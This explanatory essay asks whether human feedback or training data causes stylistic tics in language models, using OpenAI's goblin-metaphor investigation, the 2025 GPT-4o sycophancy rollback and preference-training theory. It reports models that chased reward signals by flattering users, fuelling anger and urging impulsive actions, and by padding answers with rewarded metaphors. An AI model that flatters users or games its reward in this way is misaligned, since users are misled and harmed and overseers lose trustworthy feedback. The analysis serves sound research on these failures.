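# Whether Human Feedback or Training Data Causes Stylistic Biases in Language Models

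## The training stages and the possible sources of a stylistic bias

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The models behind chatbots go through several stages of training, and many develop recognisable habits of style, overusing certain words, sentence patterns or forms of praise. From GPT-5.1 onwards, for example, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit to a training reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI does not say that human raters produced that reward.

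People commonly attribute stylistic biases in language models to human feedback or to training data. In the first explanation, people who compared answers liked the style, and training amplified their preference. In the second, the model picked up the style from text it learned to imitate. Nobody can test either explanation as it stands, because "human feedback" and "training data" each cover several different things that enter training at different points.

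### From web text to a finished assistant

Suppose a user asks why a program runs slowly. A plain answer would be "Your inner loop repeats the same database query. Move the query outside the loop." A goblin answer would be "A little goblin in your inner loop repeats the same database query. Move the query outside the loop." These answers form a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of a text that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one stylistic feature, in this case the goblin metaphor.

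In pretraining, the first stage, developers train a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant. Nobody scores either answer at this stage. The base model gives each answer some probability as a continuation of the question, and the goblin answer's probability depends on how often goblins appear near faulty software in the pretraining text.

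Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful here because its developers published the data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and then 100 billion for midtraining, a shorter phase on text chosen to build particular skills. They deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces (the reasoning some models write out before answering) in the midtraining text. So even a base model may have learned from text that other models wrote, and a goblin habit in a base model would not prove that people on the web write that way.

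Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model to imitate example answers to prompts. If the goblin answer is one of the examples, the model becomes more likely to write it, and probably more likely to write similar metaphors elsewhere. This stage doesn't compare it with the plain answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the examples for ChatGPT as ideal responses from humans or existing models, so an assistant can pick up another assistant's style. The SFT set for the Olmo 3 Instruct models covers more than 2.1 million prompts, and Ettinger and colleagues replaced the answers that came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

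Preference labelling comes next. A labeller sees the prompt with both answers and marks one as better, which yields a record with a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), points out that the chosen answer need not be good, only better than the alternative. Some interfaces also let labellers rate how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually reduce this rating to a win or a loss before training. If the goblin answer wins, the record doesn't show why. The labeller might like goblins, or might have picked at random between two equally good pieces of advice. Labellers can also choose only between the answers they are shown, which developers prefer to generate with the model in training or a closely related one. If neither answer mentions a goblin, the labeller's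 choice can't favour goblins.

Developers train a separate reward model on many of these choices until it tends to score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists some of the things that this single score combines: helpfulness and honesty, but also tone, format, length, taste, the labeller's culture and even the interface. After training, the reward model can score an answer about tax law that mentions a goblin, though no labeller ever saw such an answer.

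In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes fresh answers to prompts, called rollouts, and a reward signal scores each one. The update then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model, the version from before preference training. If the reward model scores the goblin answer slightly higher than the plain one, training makes goblins more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, a fixed rule replaces the reward model, for instance a check that a sum is right. A rule based only on whether the program now runs faster would score the two answers equally.

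Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the labelled pairs, without a reward model or rollouts, so that the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers can combine DPO with reinforcement learning. Olmo 3, for example, goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

### Several kinds of feedback, several kinds of data

In the narrowest sense, human feedback is a paid rater's comparison of two answers under written guidelines. Users also give feedback when they press thumbs up or thumbs down or continue the conversation, but they follow no guidelines. Their signals are sparse and have their own quirks. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users gave the heart-shaped "Love" reaction to about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot, often to end a conversation warmly.

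A reward model is a separate possible source of bias from the raters or users it is fitted to, because it may give high scores to something they never favoured. Meta's system for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger keeps raters, users and reward models distinct. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) fitted their main reward model to trained annotators' rankings, and separate auxiliary models to users' behaviour, such as a thumbs up or a reply within ten minutes. They filtered the pairs by difference in length and in number of emojis so that the reward model would not rely on either. To counter verbal tics, they also asked annotators to flag "templated" responses, which repeat a phrase across conversations.

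Other scores involve no rater or user. An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores answers in a person's place. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues made some preference pairs with a GPT judge and others by a rule of thumb, choosing a large model's answer over a tiny model's. No person picked the winners, but the pairs still favoured longer answers. In a fifth of them, the chosen answer was longer by more than 500 tokens, until the developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat data. A habit that appears during preference training therefore does not prove that people prefer it. Developers may also design a reward to encourage a persona, as OpenAI did with "Nerdy". Such a reward reflects the developers' idea of the persona, regardless of who or what computes the scores.

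"Training data" is just as loose a term. It can mean web text, example answers written by people, or answers that a model wrote and developers reused as examples. Reused answers can carry the effects of feedback. Nie and colleagues applied rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and a scoring model selects which to keep as training examples. If users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had shaped the scoring model and it selected the goblin answer, the next assistant would learn the goblin by imitating SFT data, but feedback would still be part of the cause. OpenAI describes a similar loop for its models' goblins, in which outputs generated during reinforcement learning became SFT examples.

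Preference data is text with labels attached, so human feedback is itself a kind of training data. It is therefore more useful to ask which source introduced or strengthened a habit, and at which stage, than to ask whether feedback or data caused it. The literature does not always make these distinctions. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), about models' overuse of emphatic self-correction, calls RLHF "probably the decisive" source and describes it as annotators ranking answers. The empirical support it cites is Juzek and Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), which compared the base version of Meta's Llama 2 with the chat version. The chat version had gone through fine-tuning as well as RLHF, so the comparison could not separate their effects, and Juzek and Ward left the question open.

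### What counts as a verbal tic

A stylistic bias is a systematic tendency to use a form of expression more than the content or the reader's request calls for. The narrowest case is a verbal tic, a single word, phrase or sentence pattern that a model overuses. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tic as a recurrent expression with only a weak tie to what the communication requires at that point. Counting alone cannot identify a tic, because some repetition is justified, as when a manual repeats its technical terms. When OpenAI searched for other creature words, it classed "raccoon" and "pigeon" as tics but found most uses of "frog" legitimate.

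Wu and colleagues propose two measures. If n out of N comparable answers contain a pattern, its incidence is I = n/N. If annotators judge that u of those answers use it unnecessarily or inappropriately, its unwarranted incidence is U = u/N. In a sample of 1,000 answers, 50 might mention frogs, 3 of them needlessly, and 20 might mention goblins, 18 of them needlessly. Frogs would then have an incidence of 5% and an unwarranted incidence of 0.3%, compared with 2% and 1.8% for goblins. Goblins would be the worse tic, even though they appear in fewer answers. Longer answers give any pattern more chances to occur, so a fair count has to adjust for length.

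Both measures need a human baseline that matches in register and purpose, since an encyclopedia article and a support chat follow different norms. Juzek and Ward built one for scientific prose. They took 10,000 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each one, then write a new abstract from the summary. They listed words that ChatGPT used significantly more than humans had, and whose use in published abstracts had also jumped between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. These criteria excluded "omicron", whose rise had an obvious reason, and "mash", which rose tenfold but which ChatGPT is not known to overuse. Twenty-one words met both criteria, including "delves" and "underscores". The design controls for topic and genre, but it doesn't show whether any particular use of "delves" was out of place.

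### Testing for a cause

To test whether a source causes a stylistic habit, researchers can change that source, hold the others fixed, and see whether the habit changes. For the goblins, that would mean training two copies of one model on the same examples and prompts, leaving the suspected reward out of one copy's training, and counting unwarranted mentions of goblins in the output of both.

Han and colleagues came close to this with the Love reactions. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, giving a reward model fitted to those reactions a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 while keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live trial, the version with the heaviest weight drew 28% more Love reactions than the baseline. The tone became visibly more positive and bubbly, and optimizing too hard for this reward produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"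 It is fair to say that the added reward caused the change in tone, with the small reservation that each reward came with its own prompts, so the mix of prompts may have shifted too. It is much less clear whether users wanted the sign-offs. They often left Love reactions as they ended a conversation, and the reward model may simply have learned to associate farewells with those reactions.

Chance is another complication, because two training runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, accounted for this in a study of cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when the same odds are worded differently. They fine-tuned two base models on each other's instruction data as well as their own, and repeated every combination with three random seeds. Across 32 biases, models with the same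 pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. That result may not apply to word choice, but the method would. Researchers could swap the example answers between two base models and see whether mentions of goblins depend on the examples or the base model.

Other kinds of evidence meet the test only in part, and even a controlled experiment has limits:

- Case reports from developers can link a habit to one particular reward in a real product. But companies often change several things at once, and outsiders cannot rerun the training.
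- Theory can explain how a slight preference might grow into a strong habit. It cannot establish that anyone had the preference.
- Experiments on raters can settle whether people or AI judges favour a style when the content is equal. They stop short of training, so the effect on a model remains an inference.
- Comparisons of checkpoints, the saved versions of a model after each stage, can date a habit. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did this for sycophancy (flattering users and affirming their beliefs) in three open model families. The SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92% as high as the versions after preference training. Each stage brings in new text, new labels and a new training method together, however, so a date is not yet a cause. Averages can also mislead. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed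 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages and found that similar average scores concealed differences in which questions a model gave way on.
- Audits can reveal that chosen answers contain more of some pattern, or that a reward model scores it higher. The pattern may only accompany better content.
- Controlled training experiments carry out the test itself, though a result from a small model may not hold for a large commercial one.
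- Trials of repairs remove or correct a suspected source and check whether the habit fades. Success is weaker evidence than it looks when the repair acts on the output, since a filter that deletes every goblin works equally well whatever put the goblins there.

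## Case reports: OpenAI's investigations of goblin metaphors and of flattery

Only a developer can look up which rewards its models received in training, so its own report is often the best evidence about a commercial product's habits. OpenAI has published two investigations relevant to style. In the goblin report, dated 29 April 2026, OpenAI traces a few odd words to one reward signal. The other report, from May 2025, covers an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and in that case OpenAI did name a signal that came from people.

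### From a complaint about tone to a reward signal

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the company to check for those words too. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time, and OpenAI describes no further inquiry until GPT-5.4.

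By the time GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, people outside OpenAI were also asking about the models' use of words like "goblin". On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, pants2 posted *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, and one user there reported seeing such words about once an hour. *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird* (Oks, 2026) gives "legal goblins" as one of the models' terms for contractual liabilities and mentions a programmer who counted more than twenty unprompted goblins in a single session. According to the forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different models, plotted the use of such words by successive GPT models and confirmed the pattern.

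This time OpenAI looked at which users were seeing the goblin metaphors. ChatGPT lets people choose a personality, which is set by a system prompt, meaning instructions placed before the conversation. The "Nerdy" prompt described a playful, wise mentor who loves science and uses playful language to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

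Those two percentages give the relative rates. Nerdy had 66.7/2.5, or about 26.7, times the average number of mentions per response. All other responses together had 33.3/97.5, or about 0.34, times the average. Dividing one by the other,

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78,

so a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely to bring up a goblin as any other response, if each mention comes from a separate response.

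OpenAI still had to explain why the model used goblin metaphors under the Nerdy personality, and why it did so more with each release. It suspected that the cause was the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither, and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to give higher scores to the rollouts with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

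That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared in responses to other users. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases, and the company concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. It then searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins, which is its evidence for the loop described earlier.

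### How common the goblins were

OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and percentages alone can mislead. A word that goes from 1 to 40 appearances per 100,000 responses has grown by the same percentage as one that goes from 1 to 40 per 1,000, but few users would notice the first increase.

The published shares do set a ceiling on how often goblins appeared outside Nerdy responses. Even if every Nerdy response had contained the word, at most 1 in 78 other responses, or about 1.3%, could have, and the real rate was presumably well below that. This assumes that a "mention" means a response containing the word; the ceiling would be higher if OpenAI counted several mentions in one response separately. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the tic appeared in almost every user conversation by the time of GPT-5.4, which is hard to believe given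 this ceiling.

Low rates also make the habit hard to check from outside. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* asked five GPT models, ten times each, what they would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. With no system prompt, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins once each, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. The author took the shortage of goblins across several such tests as evidence against an effect of RLHF, but ten answers per model are far too few. If a model mentions goblins in 1 answer out of 100, a batch of ten will contain none about 90% of the time. Most of the other prompts asked for a single word, such as a creature beginning with G, which is a poor way to find a habit that appears in metaphors.

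### The prompt or the reward

The most obvious alternative to OpenAI's explanation is that the Nerdy prompt itself produced the goblin metaphors. The prompt asks for playful language, so a model might mention goblins even if no reward had ever favoured them. The 78-fold gap cannot distinguish between these explanations, because every Nerdy response came from a model that had been trained with the reward and given the prompt.

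Changes over time are more informative. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart comparing goblin mentions under GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.4 (three months later).

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Multiple of the GPT-5.2 level |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
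| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | slight decrease | just under 1 |

Users could choose Nerdy with either model, so unless OpenAI rewrote the prompt in between, which it doesn't mention doing, a change in the model must have contributed to the fortyfold rise. The prompt still mattered, because it brought out the habit far more strongly than the default personality did. Training probably made the model more likely to mention goblins, and the Nerdy prompt gave it more occasions to do so.

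### What the audit of rewards can show

The comparison of rollouts is the strongest part of OpenAI's case. Both groups of answers responded to the same task, so differences between tasks cannot explain the difference in score. But the answers were not counterfactual pairs, identical except for the goblin. An answer that mentions a goblin is likely to be more playful throughout, so a reward for playfulness would score it higher even if the goblin itself had no effect.

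Whether the reward was for goblins specifically or for playful writing in general matters more for fixing the problem than for explaining how goblins spread. If goblins tended to appear in playful answers, rewarding those answers would have spread them even if the goblins themselves did not raise the score. But if the reward is for a whole style, a developer who removes only a specific preference for goblins will make little progress, because another whimsical word can take their place.

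The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which creature answers had a positive "uplift" in score, by whatever margin, not the size of the effect. OpenAI publishes neither the margins nor the number of datasets, and the number affects how easily chance could explain the result. For instance, 76.2% could mean 16 datasets out of 21. If each dataset were a coin toss, a signal with no bias either way would do at least that well about once in 75 audits. OpenAI also picked out this signal because it looked unusual among several, which makes a fluke more likely. With hundreds of datasets, chance would not be a serious concern.

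OpenAI trains its models with reward signals from several sources, and it doesn't report whether answers mentioning creatures still scored higher when all the signals were combined. The rise in mentions during training suggests that they did, but OpenAI reports no comparison run with only the Nerdy reward removed. Laboratory experiments that train models on goblin mentions can show that the mechanism works, but they can't establish what happened in GPT-5.4.

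### How the habit reached everyone else

OpenAI's evidence for transfer is that goblin mentions grew by similar proportions with and without the Nerdy prompt. As a hypothetical example, mentions might rise from 10 to 40 per 10,000 answers with the prompt and from 1 to 4 without it. Transfer would produce this pattern, but so would a different reward that favoured vivid metaphors and was active in both conditions. A training run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between these explanations.

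The figures from live use don't match OpenAI's claim of "nearly the same relative proportion". Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions grew about fortyfold under Nerdy and only 1.6-fold under the default personality, so the ratio between the two grew about 24-fold. OpenAI does not discuss the mismatch. It may arise because the training samples come from a model partway through training, while the live figures compare two finished products, whose users choose different personalities for different kinds of conversation. Later training may also have reduced the mentions in ordinary answers. The claim holds for OpenAI's training samples but should not be taken as a description of what ChatGPT's users saw.

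GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy personality. It came out in April 2026 and never offered Nerdy, yet OpenAI measured more mentions of goblins and gremlins in its live answers than in GPT-5.4's, so the tendency must have been in the model itself. Its SFT data contained creature words, which makes model outputs reused as training data a likely source.

Another possible explanation is the Nerdy personality's reward, which may well have been active during some of GPT-5.5's own training. That training began before OpenAI had found the cause, and launching a model without a personality doesn't mean it was trained without that personality's reward. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward was active, how many of the SFT examples contained creature words, or how many of those were rollouts from earlier models.

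### Goblins before GPT-5.1

A reward can only strengthen what a model already writes at least occasionally, so something else must explain the first goblin mentions. OpenAI allows that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1, and users' records support this. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a search of the blogger's own chat history. "Gremlin" first appears on 23 November 2024 in a GPT-4o answer, a year before GPT-5.1, and then often in March and April 2025. "Goblin" first appears on 27 March 2025, in a conversation that no longer loads, so it is unclear which model was used. Forum users also date goblin mentions to April 2025.

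One person's chats cannot establish a rate. They are enough to show that ChatGPT was using these words well before the launch of GPT-5.1.

Training text is an obvious possible source of the goblin metaphors. Ace Linguist points to Tumblr, a blogging site where people have long called themselves gremlins and "art goblins", and to Reddit, where the usage spread. OpenAI reportedly made deals in 2024 to train on text from both. Commenters in the thread that pants2 started suggested instead that engineers use such words for hidden faults and that the model had learned their jargon. An engineer with twenty years' experience replied that the phrase had never come up at work. Nobody in either discussion had access to the training text, so both suggestions remain guesses.

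OpenAI's argument against a web origin is weak. OpenAI reasons that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT instead of clustering in the Nerdy personality. But a model that has learned internet slang should use it mostly where the tone is casual or playful, so the clustering is compatible with a web origin. The blogger Ace Linguist saw the creatures in casual chats but never in Codex, which the blogger always addressed in an authoritative voice. Web text is a much less convincing explanation for the fortyfold rise in three months, and a reward is a better candidate.

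### Who gave the rewards

OpenAI explains the cause mainly in one sentence, "We unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures," where "we" means the company. OpenAI never mentions raters in its explanation and describes the source of the scores only as a reward signal.

Oks quotes most of that sentence but replaces "we" with "human raters". In the essay, which he published on his own site on 6 May 2026, he says that OpenAI asked these raters to score how well outputs followed the Nerdy prompt, and that they consistently gave better scores to outputs that mentioned goblins. None of this is in OpenAI's post. Oks also calls the signal a reward model, a more specific claim than OpenAI makes, and changes 76.2% of datasets to "76 percent of cases". A percentage of datasets can differ a lot from a percentage of cases, because a dataset of 1,000 comparisons could count in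 full towards OpenAI's figure even if the creature answer won only 520 of them.

Others made the same substitution. eWeek wrote that human reviewers had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors. Its example, a messy database described as a "goblin's hoard", does not appear in OpenAI's post. Christoph Riedl, a professor of information systems, told Northeastern Global News that the likely source was a fine-tuning stage in which humans give feedback on responses, and he mentioned signals from users. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* doesn't mention raters, but it says the signal was meant to flag good answers. That would make it a general measure of quality, but OpenAI had built it for one personality.

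*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* shows that people were speculating about raters before OpenAI explained the goblin metaphors. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of RLHF raters had been very fond of goblin imagery and that some quirk of training had overemphasised their feedback. Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, hoped that the human labellers simply loved goblins. A later note on the page links to OpenAI's post and says Alexander was right. OpenAI confirmed that training had amplified a reward for creature metaphors, but not that any rater was fond of them.

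Raters may still have been involved. OpenAI could have trained a reward model on people's comparisons of Nerdy answers. Or it could have had an AI judge score each answer against a written description of the personality, in which case the preference for goblins might reflect how a language model interprets "playful". OpenAI's phrase "We unknowingly gave" fits both possibilities, but new guidelines for raters would help only in the first case.

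The main argument in Oks is that a single score for a whole answer doesn't show which features earned it, so a model that learns from such scores does well to reproduce all of them. Oks compares this to early Mesoamerican farmers, who learned to soak maize in an alkaline solution, which prevented a deficiency disease, and also blew on the maize before cooking it, which did nothing. They could see that the whole procedure worked but not which part was responsible. The argument applies whether the score comes from a person, a reward model or an AI judge.

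### The remedies and their results

Goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. OpenAI attributes the drop to the retirement. Nerdy had produced two-thirds of all goblin mentions in ChatGPT, so if its users switched to other personalities and saw goblins at the usual rate for those personalities, total mentions would fall to about 34% of their earlier level. The drop confirms that the Nerdy prompt was bringing out the habit, but it provides no evidence about the reward, because withdrawing a prompt does not undo a model's training.

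In training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. When employees tested that model in Codex, they immediately noticed its frequent mentions of goblins, and the company added an instruction to its prompt. Willison (2026) reproduces the wording, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and any other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. According to a report quoted on Slashdot, the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions for GPT-5.5 but not in the instructions for earlier models in the same file. Futurism's *Creature Feature* reports that Nik Pash, who works on Codex, confirmed that the goblins were one of the reasons for the ban.

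The Codex instruction suppresses the words without removing the tendency, and OpenAI published a command that lets users launch Codex without it. A later model trained without the Nerdy reward or the recycled examples would be a better test of OpenAI's diagnosis, but the company does not appear to have published goblin counts for GPT-5.6 or any GPT-6 model. Even a low count would leave some doubt about the cause, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, and either measure might have been enough.

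### The flattery of GPT-4o

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI had investigated a different change in ChatGPT's behaviour. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, and the problem went beyond style because the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

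OpenAI's short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its fuller post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users. Human feedback was therefore involved, though it came from users rather than paid raters.

OpenAI believes that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check and that the changes in the update weakened that signal's influence. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 3 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal counts for half as much as the primary one, flattery loses overall by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 points. If both count equally, flattery wins by 1 point, so training favors it even though users' tastes and the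 primary signal are unchanged.

A preference among users can therefore be present in the data without causing harm until a developer gives it more weight. The result depended on OpenAI's decision about how much the feedback should count, as well as on the feedback itself.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence about the goblins. OpenAI called it an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI thought each might have played a part once they were combined. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It said only that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift. The post-mortem contains no audit of scores like the one for the goblins, and no version of the update trained without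 the thumbs signal. The rollback undid every change at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of that signal.

OpenAI shows that a particular reward signal scored responses higher when they used goblin metaphors, but doesn't reveal where this bias came from. In the GPT-4o case, it identifies people as the source of a reward signal, but gives little evidence of how much of the flattery that signal produced.

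Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use, and they seemed to like it. Their approval doesn't show that they wanted flattery, because they were judging the whole update, including its newer data and other changes. The test was also a poor safeguard against flattery, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A model that has learned to collect thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, even if it gets them by flattering users.

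Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its change of tone and style. But the company had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it launched the model because its other evaluations looked good and users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. Its first statement promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, since their reactions to single answers had poorly predicted how they would feel about the model over time. Goblin metaphors are also hard to judge from single answers. OpenAI remarks that one "little goblin" in an answer could be charming. A person or an AI judge who scores answers one at a time can't see how often the metaphor recurs in other answers.

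## Theory: how a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Suppose that people comparing the two answers about the slow program choose the goblin version 52.4% of the time, a figure taken from an experiment on raters. Distinguishing this from an even split would take about 1,700 comparisons. Training can still turn such a slight preference into a habit that appears in most of a model's answers, or it can leave the habit barely noticeable. The outcome depends mainly on how often the model already mentioned goblins and how strongly training optimizes for the preference. The standard theory of preference training gives a formula for combining these two factors.

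### From a choice to a reward gap

The usual description of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score called its reward. Let x be the prompt, y₁ and y₂ two answers to it, and r(x, y) the reward of an answer y. The probability that a rater prefers y₁ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

This is a logistic function of the reward gap, the difference between the two rewards. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. Solving for the gap g in the goblin example gives

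g = ln(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096.

A reward model that fits these choices exactly will score the goblin version 0.096 higher than the plain one.

### From a reward gap to a habit

Reinforcement learning then looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(P₁ ‖ P₀).

P₀(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and P₁(y | x) is the same probability after training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of ln[P₁(y | x) / P₀(y | x)] over the trained model's answers, and it is zero if the two models are identical. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty on drift, so a small β means strong optimization.

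*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible model in a few lines. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot bring any gain. That requires r(x, y) − β ln[P₁(y | x) / P₀(y | x)] to have the same value for every answer, and solving for P₁ gives

P₁(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

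where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims at the same optimum.

Dividing this formula for the goblin answer by the one for the plain answer removes Z(x). What remains is the ratio of their probabilities before training, multiplied by exp(g/β). Now suppose that goblins are equally common among good and bad answers and always add g to the reward. The same multiplication then applies to goblin answers as a group. If f₀ is the share of answers with a goblin before training and f₁ the share afterwards,

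ln[f₁ / (1 − f₁)] = ln[f₀ / (1 − f₀)] + g/β.

The fraction f / (1 − f) is the odds of a goblin, and its logarithm is the log-odds. Training adds g/β to the log-odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds by exp(g/β). Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, use this identity to calculate how far a model must move to reach a chosen rate. For the 52.4% preference it gives these rates:

| Starting rate | β = 0.1 (odds × 2.6) | β = 0.05 (odds × 6.8) | β = 0.02 (odds × 122) |
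|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 6.5% | 55% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 1.2% |

The raters have the same slight preference in all six cases. Cutting β to a fifth raises the exponent fivefold, from 0.96 to 4.8, but raises the multiplier from 2.6 to 122. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and that at a β of 0.001 the optimum effectively contains a single solution.

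The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β. Reward scales differ widely between models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to one question. The variance of the scores ranged from less than 0.001 in one model to about 12 in another.

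### Why feedback has no fixed percentage of the blame

With β at 0.02 and a starting rate of 1%, the trained model mentions goblins in 55% of its answers. Without the feedback, the rate would stay at 1%, so feedback seems to account for 54 of the 55 percentage points. If the feedback stays the same and the starting rate falls to 0.01%, the final rate is 1.2%. By the same reasoning, earlier training also accounts for about 54 of the 55 points. The two shares add up to nearly 200% because the effects of feedback and earlier training multiply each other.

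On the log-odds scale, the contributions of earlier training and feedback do add up, but no single percentage of a habit can be attributed to feedback, because the split depends on an arbitrary choice of baseline. Compared with a model that starts at 0.01% and gets no feedback, earlier training contributes 4.6 and feedback 4.8, about half each. With a baseline of 0.1%, earlier training contributes only 2.3, and feedback's share rises to two-thirds.

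Earlier training also limits what feedback can select. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, no reward can raise that probability. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that this holds even when only the reward counts. Language models rarely give a phrase a probability of exactly zero, so the practical limit comes from sampling. A phrase that turns up once in a million answers has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100,000 rollouts, and reinforcement learning can't reward a phrase that never appears. DPO can avoid this sampling limit because the answers in its labelled pairs may come from another model.

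A reward can also leave an existing habit unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. If a rule checks only whether the program now runs faster, and goblins are equally common in right and wrong answers, the model should mention goblins as often after training as it did before.

### What a score for a whole answer rewards

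The reward signal is usually a single number for a whole answer, so a high score makes both the goblin and the advice about the loop more likely. Lambert mentions written comments and feedback on individual tokens as richer alternatives, though both make collecting the data more complicated.

A feature of a rewarded answer doesn't necessarily spread. If goblins are as common in low-scoring rollouts as in high-scoring ones, the increases and decreases in their probability cancel out over many updates. With few rollouts they may not, and goblins can become more common just because they happened to appear in good answers.

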